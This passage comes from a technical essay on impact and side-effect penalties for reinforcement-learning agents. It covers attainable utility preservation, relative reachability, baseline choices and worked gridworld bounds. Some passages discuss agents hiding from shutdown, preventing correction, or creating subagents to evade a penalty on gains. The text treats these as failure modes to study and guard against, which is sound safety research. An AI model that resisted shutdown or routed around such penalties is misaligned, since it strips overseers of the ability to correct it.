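When all states have the same average reward, the first term of R′ is constant, and Turner and colleagues proved that the assistant should then consider only its average ability at the moment of the reveal. AUP's sampling distribution meets this condition, so an AUP agent's task must come from outside the distribution. In the comparison with the game, the task's reward takes the place of r̄, although uniform random rewards would never average to it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game.

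They regarded the future-task reward as approximately the case with D uniform over goal indicators, but it differs from Theorem 2.9 in several details. Krakovna and colleagues used γ both as the probability that the task continues and as the discount for delay in the future task, whereas the theorem uses p for the first and γ for the second. They also chose the weight β freely, while the theorem's weight follows from p. The current task is again a separate reward, because the average of all goal indicators is 1/|S| in every state and so specifies no task. Finally, their future task ends when the agent reaches the goal, but the theorem's rewards accrue at every step.

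A more serious limitation for both methods is that nothing the assistant does in the game can affect when the human reveals the reward. Turner and colleagues warned that an agent sharing an environment with people might increase its ability by preventing them from correcting it, or might wander too far away for anyone to reach it. The theorem would account for the agent's extra ability but not for people's lost chance to correct it.

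### From one goal to white noise

Theorem 2.9 accepts goal indicators and dense random rewards alike, which raises the question of what lies between them. Work on zero-shot reinforcement learning supplies an answer. There, an agent trains before anyone has told it the reward, so that it can act as soon as it receives one, and the trainer has to guess a distribution of rewards in advance. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, defined a family of "scattered" rewards that connects the two kinds. To draw one:

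1. Choose a number of goals, k.
2. Draw k states s₁ to s_k from ρ, the distribution of states in the training data.
3. Draw a weight w_i for each from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Add up the weighted goals:

r(s) = (1/√k) · the sum over i of w_i · 1[s = s_i] / ρ(s_i),

where 1[s = s_i] is 1 if s is the i-th goal and 0 otherwise. Dividing by ρ keeps the rewards meaningful in continuous spaces, where the chance of hitting any exact point would otherwise make every value 0.

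With k = 1, only one state has a non-zero reward. If its weight is positive, the reward is a scaled goal indicator, and if the weight is negative, the state is one to avoid. In a world with 10,000 equally likely states, k = 100 leaves at least 9,900 of them at zero, and k = 10,000 leaves about 37% at zero. With k = 1,000,000, each state receives about a hundred contributions. As k tends to infinity, the rewards become white noise, with an independent Gaussian value for every state.

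The factor 1/√k keeps the variance of the reward in state s at 1/ρ(s) for every k. The mean is always 0, and the rewards in any two states are uncorrelated. A fixed policy, chosen without regard to the reward, therefore has the same average value and the same variance at k = 1 as in the limit. The optimal value does depend on k, because the agent chooses its policy after learning where the reward is. Side-effect penalties use optimal values, so they also depend on k.

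AUP's rewards are close to the white-noise end. Like white noise, they are independent from state to state, but they are bounded, which affects how much an agent loses when its options shrink. If the 1,000 states of the earlier example had standard Gaussian rewards, making half of them unreachable would lower the expected best reward from about 3.24 to 3.04, a loss of 6%. The loss is 0.1% for uniform rewards and 50% for goal indicators. A very high Gaussian reward is harder to replace than a very high uniform one, because the highest uniform rewards are all just below 1.

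Ollivier was wary of using dense rewards alone for a different reason. Zero-shot methods compress each reward function into a few numbers, called features, before choosing a policy. If the agent may keep only one feature, can reach and remain in every state, and is patient, then its best strategy under any dense Gaussian distribution is to compare the rewards of two particular states and go to the better one. Goal-reaching tasks rule out such a narrow feature because the goal could be anywhere. Ollivier therefore suggested training on a mixture of dense and sparse rewards. A side-effect penalty could use the same mixture. If the penalty is an average, a distribution that is half goal indicators and half dense rewards gives the mean of the two penalties, provided the designer first puts their values on a common scale.

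Drawing each state's reward independently is questionable. Two states that differ only in the position of one dust particle receive unrelated rewards, so an agent could be penalized for disturbing the dust. On AXRP, the interviewer raised the example of a gas, where people care about temperature and pressure rather than individual molecules. Turner replied that the auxiliary rewards should have the same type as the useful part of the real objective, which probably groups the world into objects and features. Later work on SafeLife, a much larger game, derived the auxiliary reward from a learned summary of the agent's observations.

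One distribution in Ollivier's paper partly does this. It makes a reward function less probable the more its values differ between consecutive states in the training data, so states that follow one another tend to have similar rewards. The two dust states would get nearly the same reward if the agent often passes between them. But the states just before and after a vase breaks would also tend to get similar rewards if the training data contain many such accidents.

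## What the inaction baseline changes

Without a baseline, the future-task reward gives an agent a reason to stop people from using things up. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a person about to eat a sandwich. Once the person eats it, the agent can do nothing else with it, so the agent earns a larger bonus by taking the sandwich away first.

Krakovna and colleagues defined this problem exactly in 2020. Their definition takes a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing, and sets the reward for the current task to 0 everywhere, so that the agent receives only the bonus. An interference incentive exists if some other policy then earns a larger discounted total from the starting state than π′ does. The agent has no acceptable reason to depart from the baseline when it has no task.

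Their simplest example has two states. Suppose the sandwich is on the plate in x₀ and gone in x₁. Doing nothing leads from x₀ to x₁, and no action leads back, but the agent can also act to keep the world in x₀. Let F(0) and F(1) be the probabilities that the future task has x₀ or x₁ as its goal. From x₀, the first goal has a value of 1 and the second a value of γ, because x₁ is one step away. From x₁, the values are 0 and 1. The agent's average ability is therefore

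A(x₀) = F(0) + γ F(1), and A(x₁) = F(1).

Both policies earn the same bonus in the first state. After that, an agent that holds on to the sandwich earns a bonus proportional to A(x₀) at every step, while an agent that does nothing earns one proportional to A(x₁). Interference pays whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1).

At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes whenever F(0) exceeds 1% of F(1), which is true of almost any task distribution. If the two goals are equally likely, its average ability is 0.995 with the sandwich and 0.5 without it. The threshold is so low because an agent in x₀ can still let the person eat whenever a task requires it, with one step's delay.

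Dense random rewards lead to the same behaviour. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average optimal value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is 0.665 in x₀ and 0.5 in x₁.

### Counting only what the baseline allows

Krakovna and colleagues repaired the bonus by adding a second simulated agent. When the real agent is in state s after T steps, the algorithm runs π′ from the starting state for T steps to find the baseline state b. It then draws a goal y and simulates one agent heading for y from s and another from b. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If they need n and n′ steps, the task contributes γ to the power max(n, n′). In a deterministic world, this is the smaller of the two reachabilities:

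γ^max(n, n′) = min( R(s;y), R(b;y) ).

If the person would have eaten the sandwich by now anyway, the agent starting from b can't reach any goal that needs the sandwich. Those goals contribute 0 whatever the real agent has done, so the real agent gains nothing from them by saving the sandwich.

For any two numbers, min(x, y) = y − max(y − x, 0). Applying this to each goal and averaging over a uniform distribution gives

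average of min( R(s;y), R(b;y) ) = A(b) − RR(s;b).

At any time step, A(b) doesn't depend on what the agent has done, so the bonus with a baseline ranks the agent's possible states at that step exactly as relative reachability does.

The four-state vase world confirms this. After the shortcut, the four goals contribute 0, 0, 0.81 and 0.9, which average 0.4275. The average ability from the baseline state is 0.9025, and the difference, 0.475, equals the RR penalty for the shortcut. After the safe crossing, the contributions are 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81, which average 0.855. This is 0.0475 below the baseline average, which again equals the RR penalty.

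### Why doing nothing becomes optimal

The proof that this removes the interference incentive takes only a few lines. Write s_T for the agent's state after T steps and b_T for the baseline state at the same time. For every task i,

min( V_i(s_T), V_i(b_T) ) ≤ V_i(b_T).

Multiplying both sides by F(i) and by the weight of step T, which is γ^T · (1 − γ) · β, and adding over all tasks and steps gives the agent's total bonus on the left. The right side becomes the total bonus of an agent that is in the baseline state at every step. In a deterministic world, an agent following π′ is always in that state, so no policy can get a larger total bonus than π′. In the sandwich example with equally likely goals, an agent that holds on to the sandwich while b is x₁ now gets an average of 0.495 per step, less than the 0.5 it would get by doing nothing.

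Krakovna and colleagues stated the result for goal indicators, but the proof uses only the facts that the minimum never exceeds V_i(b) and equals V_i(b) when s = b. The result therefore holds when the functions V_i are the optimal values of any rewards, with any weights. Dense random rewards are just as safe from interference as goal states, provided the designer applies the minimum to each reward separately.

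The proof assumes that the current task doesn't end, so it gives every step a weight of 1 − γ. The full future-task reward gives the final state a weight of 1. An agent that finishes before the person would have eaten can therefore collect a bonus that still counts tasks involving the sandwich. This can give the agent a reason to finish early, but not to take the sandwich.

### A baseline that filters nothing

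Turner and colleagues also derive a penalty with a baseline for their delayed-specification game (Proposition 3.3), but it doesn't give the same protection. That penalty averages the plain differences V_r(b) − V_r(s). Because the assistant can't influence V_r(b), including it changes no decision, and a policy that was best because it interfered is still best.

The sandwich example shows what the choice of difference function does. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, γ = 0.99, and the agent keeps the world in x₀ while the baseline state is x₁.

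| Difference function | Penalty on goal x₀ | Penalty on goal x₁ | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | −1 | 0.01 | −0.495 |
| Truncated difference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Absolute difference | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

Doing nothing gives a penalty of 0 in all three rows. With the plain difference, the agent receives a reward of 0.495 for interfering, since a negative penalty is a reward. The truncated difference removes that reward, and the absolute difference turns it into a large penalty.

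The plain difference is correct within the game, where the human only reveals a reward function and so never eats anything. It becomes a problem when a designer applies the formula in a setting where people use things up, and expects the term V_r(b) to remove the agent's incentive to protect those things.

The designer also has to truncate before averaging, or gains on some tasks could cancel losses on others. In a 2018 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase then breaks. The tasks the agent gains by having the sushi could offset the loss of the vase in the average.

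### When chance is involved

The proof needs the agent to receive full credit whenever s = b, and the rule with two simulated agents doesn't guarantee this when outcomes are random. Suppose that a goal takes either 1 step or 3 steps to reach, with equal probability, and that γ = 0.9. Its value is (0.9 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8145. If both simulated agents start from the same state but have independent luck, they both arrive in one step only a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one of them needs three steps, so the task contributes

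0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.729 = 0.772.

The real agent could do better by moving to a state from which the goal is always one step away. Only the other agent's luck would then matter, and the task would again contribute 0.8145. The agent has a reason to move there even without a current task, which is by definition an interference incentive.

Using the smaller of the two expected values would solve this part of the problem, but chance also affects the outcome of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing still in a room when a person walks in. One time in ten, the person knocks over a vase. The agent should neither prevent this nor break the vase itself. Suppose a future task is worth 1 with the vase and 0 without it. If the baseline averages over both outcomes, the task has a baseline value of 0.9, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 for a broken vase no matter who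 broke it. If the baseline instead follows what the person was going to do, the penalty is 0 when the person breaks the vase and 1 when the agent does.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggested conditioning on the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, and making the baseline policy optimal for each seed separately. Sharing a seed would also give two simulated agents in the same state the same chance events, which would restore the missing credit in the first example. But the researchers didn't know how to implement this outside a simulator.

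Even with a known seed, comparing against one exact course of events can be too strict. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, small actions soon lead to a completely different state. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of lifting a finger, which can change the weather and eventually which people are born. If the penalty counts such changes, the agent will do nothing unless the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty may permit real damage.

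Lindner and colleagues proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's plan with those under the baseline policy, an idea they credit to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In the room with the vase, doing nothing would then carry no penalty, because it leaves the chance of a broken vase at 10%. But a plan to stop the person and then break the vase one time in ten would also leave that chance at 10%. Comparing probabilities makes the penalty less sensitive to chaos but loses some information about who caused what.

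### Counting gains as well as losses

The truncated and absolute differences both remove the interference incentive in a deterministic world, because neither penalty is ever negative and both are 0 when s = b. They differ in how they treat an agent that becomes more able than it would have been by default.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues argued for penalizing gains in optimal value because people must be able to correct the agent as well as redirect it. Suppose the designers are about to shut a robot down, so the inaction baseline leads to shutdown. If the robot hides in the factory, it can still pursue its auxiliary rewards, which it could not do after shutdown. Hiding therefore increases its optimal values relative to the baseline. For an auxiliary reward of 1 at every step while the robot is on, the increase is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996. The absolute difference includes all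 of this increase, while the truncated difference omits it.

Penalizing gains has drawbacks. In the vase world, each crossing brings the agent closer to two states and takes it further from others. The absolute difference doubles the penalty for the safe crossing from 0.0475 to 0.095, but raises the penalty for the shortcut only from 0.475 to 0.5225. The shortcut's penalty is now 5.5 times that of the safe crossing, down from ten times. Krakovna and colleagues also warned that the absolute difference can discourage changes people want. For example, it would penalize a robot for repairing a machine, because the repair makes more tasks possible.

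The protection against avoiding shutdown may also fail if the agent can build other agents. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier result that an agent can get around a penalty on its own gains by creating a subagent and leaving it to act independently. The optimal values measure only what the original agent can do, so they don't include the subagent's power. This method doesn't work against a penalty on losses.

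Experiments have given limited guidance on this choice. In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested AUP without the absolute value in two gridworlds and found the same behaviour as with ordinary AUP. As they wrote the formula, this version penalizes average gains and rewards average losses, the reverse of Proposition 3.3, so those two worlds can't show which function is better. Turner and colleagues called the choice of baseline and difference function "more of an art than a science".

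### Which baseline state to use

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but with it the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands. A penalty that compares abilities with those in the starting state therefore reintroduces the incentive to interfere, because the agent must save the sandwich to avoid being penalized.

The inaction baseline, which the proof above uses, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It avoids interference but can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In the conveyor-belt world of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent saves it, every later state differs from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting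 the vase back on the belt.

Whether the agent offsets its action depends on the difference function. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting the agent doesn't lose access to any state, and the truncated difference produces no penalty to offset. The absolute difference still penalizes the agent for gaining access to states where the vase is intact.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the agent's last action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized only once for saving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline for the same reason.

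A comparison over one step can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout that begins after the agent's action with one that begins after it has done nothing for a step. Krakovna and colleagues compared rollouts using the value

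RV_r(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V_r(s) + γ V_r(I(s)) + γ² V_r(I(I(s))) + … ],

where I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues objected that a rollout also prevents the agent from finishing what it has begun. If the agent jumps, for example, the rollout doesn't let it prepare to land.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give the wrong incentive. In the Door example of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one where the agent never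 opened the door and the vase is intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door behind it.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), described a more serious case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will keep moving unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the collision, so braking would probably bring a further penalty.

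The future-task bonus and RR are also no longer equivalent under the stepwise baseline, because the baseline state depends on the agent's earlier actions. In Sushi, taking the dish off the belt raises A(b) at every later step, since the dish would then still be there if the agent did nothing. A bonus based on the minimum would reward this, but the RR penalty would not, because it leaves out A(b).

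Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only the first is desirable. Krakovna distinguishes them by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's purpose. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, but it takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact. She proposed using the inaction baseline and encoding this distinction in the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent at every step when the vase is intact.

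Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work might also make it accept other side effects. Many tasks have no single state that marks their completion. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Krakovna also suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. The agent would then have no reason to put the vase back, but would still have a reason to close the door before it reached the store. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Naiff and Goel considered applying the inaction baseline over a limited period, so that the agent has a reason to undo recent changes but not old ones. Reversing an old change could do more harm than leaving it alone, because people may have made plans that depend on it.

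All of these baselines except the starting state also need a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a driver on a winding road who takes no action will crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. The driver would need a baseline policy that follows the road, which is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Even then, the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes using inaction as a reference point for measuring impact from using it as a standard for judging how well an agent has performed.

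## Whether goal states cover every reward

In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues noted the idea behind attainable utility preservation, that value may be "richer than mere reachability of states". A year later they expected goal indicators to be enough. One argument for that expectation looks like a proof. A reward function on states is a list of numbers, one per state, and there is a goal indicator for every state. Let 1_y be the reward function that pays 1 at every step the agent spends in y and 0 elsewhere. Then any reward function r is a weighted sum of these:

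r = the sum over y of r(y) · 1_y.

For a fixed policy, values add up in the same way. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is each entry times the matching reward, added up. It follows that

V_r^π(s) = the sum over y of r(y) · V_y^π(s),

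where V_y^π is the value of policy π when only y pays. If optimal values obeyed this equation too, the loss on any reward function would be the weighted sum of the losses on single states. An agent that kept every state as easy to reach as before would then keep its ability at every reward.

### Why optimal values do not add up

Optimal values don't obey the equation, because the agent must use a single policy for the whole of r, whereas the terms on the right allow a different policy for each state. In the four-state vase world, suppose γ = 0.9 and both states where the vase is intact have a reward of 1. An agent that starts on the left with the vase intact receives 1 at every step, so its optimal value is 10. If only the left intact-vase state has a reward, the optimal value is also 10. If only the right one does, the optimal value is 9, because the agent has to cross first. These two values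 sum to 19 rather than 10, because the agent can't be on both sides of the room at once.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the general form of the optimal value:

V_r(s) = max over f of [ the sum over y of f(y) · r(y) ],

where f ranges over the discounted visit counts that the agent's policies can produce from s. For each f, the sum is linear in r. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, which means that the optimal value of the average of two reward functions is at most the average of their optimal values.

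Convexity still leaves some information in the goal indicators. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, proved inequalities for combined tasks that hold in random worlds and for arbitrary rewards. If a reward function is a weighted sum of others, with no negative weights, its optimal value is at most the weighted sum of theirs. If it pays the largest of several rewards at each step, its optimal value is at least the largest of theirs. Two different states never pay at the same moment, so for single-state rewards the sum and the largest are the same reward function, and both inequalities apply:

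max over y of r(y) · V_y(s) ≤ V_r(s) ≤ the sum over y of r(y) · V_y(s).

In the example, these inequalities put the value between 10 and 19, a range too wide to limit a loss. Limiting V_r(b) − V_r(s) from above requires an upper bound on V_r(b), here 19, and a lower bound on V_r(s), here 10. The inequalities would therefore allow a loss of 9 even if every single-state value stayed the same.

### Tasks that pay once, at the end

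For one large class of tasks the goal indicators really do contain everything. Suppose the world is deterministic and the task pays once, when the agent chooses to stop in some state g, with a reward r(g) between 0 and 1. The agent picks the most worthwhile destination and goes there, so

V_r(s) = max over g of r(g) · R(s;g).

For example, a robot has to put a parcel on a shelf. Shelf A gives a reward of 1 and is three steps away, and shelf B gives a reward of 0.8 and is one step away. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.729 and B is worth 0.72, so the robot goes to A. If it blocks the way to A, it can still get 0.72 at B, so it loses only 0.009 on this task, but it loses the full 0.729 on the goal indicator for A.

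No task in the class can lose more than the worst goal indicator does. Let g be the best destination from b. From s, the agent could still head for g, so V_r(s) is at least r(g) · R(s;g), and therefore

V_r(b) − V_r(s) ≤ r(g) · [ R(b;g) − R(s;g) ].

The right-hand side is at most the loss on the goal indicator for g. Since goal indicators are also tasks of this kind, the worst-case loss over the class equals the largest loss on any goal indicator. Krakovna and colleagues were therefore right that simple goals are sufficient for these tasks in a predictable environment.

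Research on combining skills relies on the same structure. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) assumed deterministic transitions, no discounting, and tasks that have the same penalty per step and differ only in the rewards for their final states. They proved that the optimal value of an action is the highest value it has for any agent committed to a single goal. An agent that has learned to reach every goal can then solve "A or B", "A and B" or "not A" without further training.

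Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, showed that two sets of values are enough for such an agent when each goal gives either a high or a low reward. One set is for the task in which every goal gives the high reward, and the other is for the task in which every goal gives the low reward. These are enough because what the agent needs to know about one goal doesn't depend on the rewards for the others. With 16 goals, the two sets cover all 65,536 possible tasks.

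The method often still works well outside these assumptions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that with random transitions and dense rewards, the combined policies were identical or very close to the optimal ones. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the agent slip in a random direction with a probability between 0 and 0.5. At low probabilities, the combined policies' return stayed close to the best achievable, but it fell further below that as slipping became more common. These results are for typical tasks, so they don't guarantee how the method will perform in the worst case.

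### Two cups and a coin flip

A small stochastic example completely separates goal indicators from other rewards. In the baseline state b, a machine has one button, which dispenses a red or a blue cup with equal probability. The agent tampers with the machine, leading to state s, where it has two buttons, one for each colour. Each button dispenses its cup half the time and otherwise jams the machine permanently. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are as follows.

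| Task | Value from b | Value from s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the red cup | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Get the blue cup | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Jam the machine | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Get either cup | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Somebody who wants a red cup has a one-in-two chance of getting it both before and after the tampering, and the same is true for a blue cup. But somebody who is merely thirsty, and would take either color, was certain of a cup before and now has a one-in-two chance. In b, one press serves both the red and blue goals, while in s each goal needs a different button and the agent can press only one. The goal indicators measure the agent's chance at each goal under the best policy for that goal, so they don't show that no single policy now serves both.

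The damage grows with the number of colours. If the original machine dispenses a cup in one of 100 colours at random, and the altered machine has 100 buttons that each work 1% of the time, every colour is exactly as reachable as before, but the chance of getting any cup at all falls from 100% to 1%.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found a related failure in their own setting. They built a world with n goals and one action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action takes the agent to a random member of its set and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. With two goals, the penalty is 0.5 for aiming at A alone and 0.125 for the action that leads to A or B at random. If only A gives a reward of 1, the agent should aim at A, for a net reward of 0.5 instead of 0.375. If both goals give a reward of 1, the random action is best, with a net reward of 0.875, even though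 it is not the best action for either goal alone. In general, each of the 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of rewarded goals has its own best action. With ten goals, there are 1,023 such actions, and no method that combines the policies for the ten single goals can find them all.

Dense random rewards can detect the damage to the cup machine, but only in some draws. Suppose that getting a cup or jamming the machine is permanent, the agent is patient, and each of the three outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent loses from the change only when the jammed machine has a lower reward than either cup, which happens in one draw out of three. In the other draws it gains, because it can now choose which cup to gamble on. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average ability rises from 0.5 to 0.583. The average truncated loss is 0.042, although the thirsty person loses 0.5 on the same scale.

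But the table leaves out two goals, the states b and s. After the tampering, the agent can never return to b, so the goal indicator for b falls from 1 to 0. That drop alone makes relative reachability over all five states 0.2.

### The return to the baseline state

The goal indicator for b limits the loss on every other reward, in random worlds as well as deterministic ones. The derivation is short. Let r be any reward function with values between 0 and 1, paid at every step. An agent in s that wants to do well on r always has the following plan available:

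1. Head for b by the policy that maximises R(s;b), ignoring all rewards on the way.
2. After arriving, act as well as possible for r.

On the way, the agent earns at least 0. If it arrives after N steps, it then has the full value V_r(b), discounted by γ^N. If it never arrives, γ^N is 0. The plan is therefore worth at least E[γ^N] · V_r(b), and since E[γ^N] is the reachability of b,

V_r(s) ≥ R(s;b) · V_r(b).

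The plan requires the agent to remember whether it has already been in b, while an ordinary policy looks only at the current state. Turner cites a standard theorem that settles this point: in a finite Markov decision process, memory doesn't increase the best discounted value an agent can achieve. Subtracting both sides from V_r(b), and using the fact that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), gives

V_r(b) − V_r(s) ≤ (1 − R(s;b)) · V_r(b) ≤ (1 − R(s;b)) / (1 − γ).

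The derivation uses only the range of r, so the bound covers goal indicators, dense random rewards and whatever reward function people turn out to want. The numerator is the unreachability penalty. If the penalty is 0.05, the agent has lost at most 5% of the largest value any reward could offer, and it keeps at least 95% of its earlier value on each reward.

If the agent can stay in b, no smaller bound is possible. The reward function that gives a reward of 1 in b and 0 elsewhere has value 1/(1 − γ) from b and R(s;b)/(1 − γ) from s, so its loss equals the bound. The table applies the bound to the vase examples, with γ = 0.9 and the intact or mended vase as the baseline. The largest possible value is 10.

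| What has happened | R(s;b) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has crossed safely | 0.9 | 1 |
| The vase is broken, and the agent can keep trying to glue it | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| The vase is broken, and the agent has one attempt to glue it | 0.45 | 5.5 |
| The vase is broken for good | 0 | 10 |

The loss for a particular reward function is usually much smaller. Of the two random draws worked through earlier, the loss was 0.17 for one after the safe crossing and 2.6 for the other after the shortcut. In the cup example, the bound of 10 is too high because the agent can't stay in b. The largest loss there is 5.5, under a reward function that gives 1 in b and for either cup at every step, and 0 otherwise.

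The idea of travelling to the other state and continuing from there is well established in the theory of learning algorithms, where rewards are often not discounted. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, credit an early version to Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. In that version, the best totals from any two states differ by at most the largest reward times the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. Dai and Walter tightened this bound by counting the reward the agent collects on the way.

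The discounted bound has the same meaning. If the return takes exactly N steps, then (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1), which is the number of steps the agent loses, with later steps counting for less. With a three-step return, the agent loses at most 2.71. Dai and Walter's refinement also applies here. If the agent earns 0.8 at each step on the way back, it loses at most 0.2 per step, or 0.54 in total. But this smaller figure depends on knowing the reward function, so it can't serve as a guarantee for all reward functions.

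For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, Turner proved that if s can reach b with probability 1, the agent does at least as well from s as from b under every reward function. A delay does not lower this average. If the agent can travel between any two states, its ability is the same in all of them. Turner also noted that the result fails when the agent might never arrive. If every action in s leads to a good state half the time and a bad one otherwise, the agent's average ability in s is midway between its ability in those two states, and so below that of the good state. The discounted bound still holds in this case, but it is weaker because R(s;b) is at most one half.

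A penalty based on goal states can use this result as long as b is one of the goals. The largest loss on any goal indicator is at least 1 − R(s;b), so dividing it by 1 − γ bounds the loss for every reward. An average over goals, however, gives b's term only a small weight. AUP has no direct counterpart to this bound, because a finite set of dense random rewards almost never includes one that resembles the goal indicator for b. A small AUP penalty therefore doesn't show that the agent can return.

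### Where the guarantee fails

The range of the rewards matters less than other departures from the assumptions. Adding a constant to every reward changes the values of b and s equally, so the loss stays the same. For rewards between −50 and 50, the bound is therefore 100 times as large as for rewards between 0 and 1, and it already includes any negative rewards the agent might receive on its way back.

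**The baseline state is not among the goals.** Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a practical version of relative reachability could use a set of representative states instead of all of them. If that set contains the two cups and the jammed machine but not b, the penalty for tampering with the machine is 0. A representative state c near b can stand in for it, because the agent can go to c first and then on to b:

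R(s;b) ≥ R(s;c) · R(c;b).

If b is two steps from c and γ = 0.9, the second factor is 0.81. Even for an agent already in c, the guarantee then only limits the loss to 1.9 out of 10, which is the reward the agent could miss during the remaining two steps. With an inaction baseline, b also changes over time, so a fixed set of goals has to include a state close to b at every step.

**The goals describe only part of the state.** Suppose a robot's battery holds enough charge to deliver two parcels, and the robot wastes half of it. If the goals are "parcel A delivered" and "parcel B delivered", the robot can still achieve either one, so it has lost nothing on these tasks, even though it can no longer deliver both. This can happen even in a deterministic environment. It also shows that the argument that complex tasks decompose into simple ones doesn't always hold. That argument works for two vases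 because keeping one intact uses up nothing that the other needs. If the goals were complete states, one of them would include both parcels being delivered, and its goal indicator would reflect the loss.

Partial observations cause the same problem. If the goal is to make the camera image look as it did before, the agent can still reach it after emptying a closed cupboard. The second step of the derivation then fails, because the optimal value in a state that looks like b may not be V_r(b). When many states satisfy a goal, the agent can count only on the lowest value among them, so the guarantee still holds for rewards that have the same optimal value in all of those states. Optimal values can differ even if the reward itself ignores the differences between the states. For example, a reward may not depend on a robot's battery charge, but the charge still determines what the robot can do next,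 and therefore how much reward it can get.

**The reward depends on history.** A guard who must stay at a post all night fails by leaving, even if the guard comes back and the world is in exactly the same state as before. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested tasks of this type, such as delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. They used a method that adds to the state a record of whether the agent has violated a constraint. After a violation, b becomes unreachable, and the bound correctly shows that the agent may have lost everything. But a designer who doesn't know which events will matter would have to record all of them. Then no past state is reachable again, and every action gets the maximum unreachability penalty.

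**The agent cannot return to b.** If R(s;b) = 0, the bound is 1/(1 − γ), which no loss can exceed anyway. R(s;b) is 0 as soon as a cook breaks an egg, whether or not the kitchen also burns down. When the agent could have stayed in b, the bound is still exact, since a reward function can be positive only when every egg is whole. A guarantee for all reward functions is the same for the broken egg and the fire, because under some reward function the agent loses everything in both cases.

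Other goal states help here, because each gives its own guarantee for people who would be as well served by that state as by the baseline. Let c be the kitchen as it was, with one egg fewer. Travelling to a state and continuing from there works for c as well as for b, so V_r(s) ≥ R(s;c) · V_r(c). For every reward function that has the same optimal value in c as in b, the loss is at most (1 − R(s;c))/(1 − γ). This bound is 4.1 out of 10 if the cook is five steps of washing up away from c, and 10 after the fire.

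The gridworld Box needs this kind of guarantee. Even on the careful route, the agent can never restore the starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. But a reward for keeping the box on its original square is worth as much in that final state as in the starting state. The agent can recover all of that value after pushing the box sideways, except what it loses to the delay, and none of it after pushing the box into the corner.

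In a world that changes by itself, an agent may be unable to return to b even if it has done no harm. In Sushi, for example, the belt has moved on by the time the agent could retrace its steps. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) contains a version of the argument for rewards and transitions that vary over time. The worse-placed agent heads for where the better-placed agent will be by the time it can catch up, rather than for where that agent started. The difference in value is at most the expected time it takes to catch up. An agent that is one square out of place can usually catch up within a few steps. But if the better-placed agent would have used those steps to take the last dish off the belt, the other agent can't catch up and really does lose value.

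### A task for every statue

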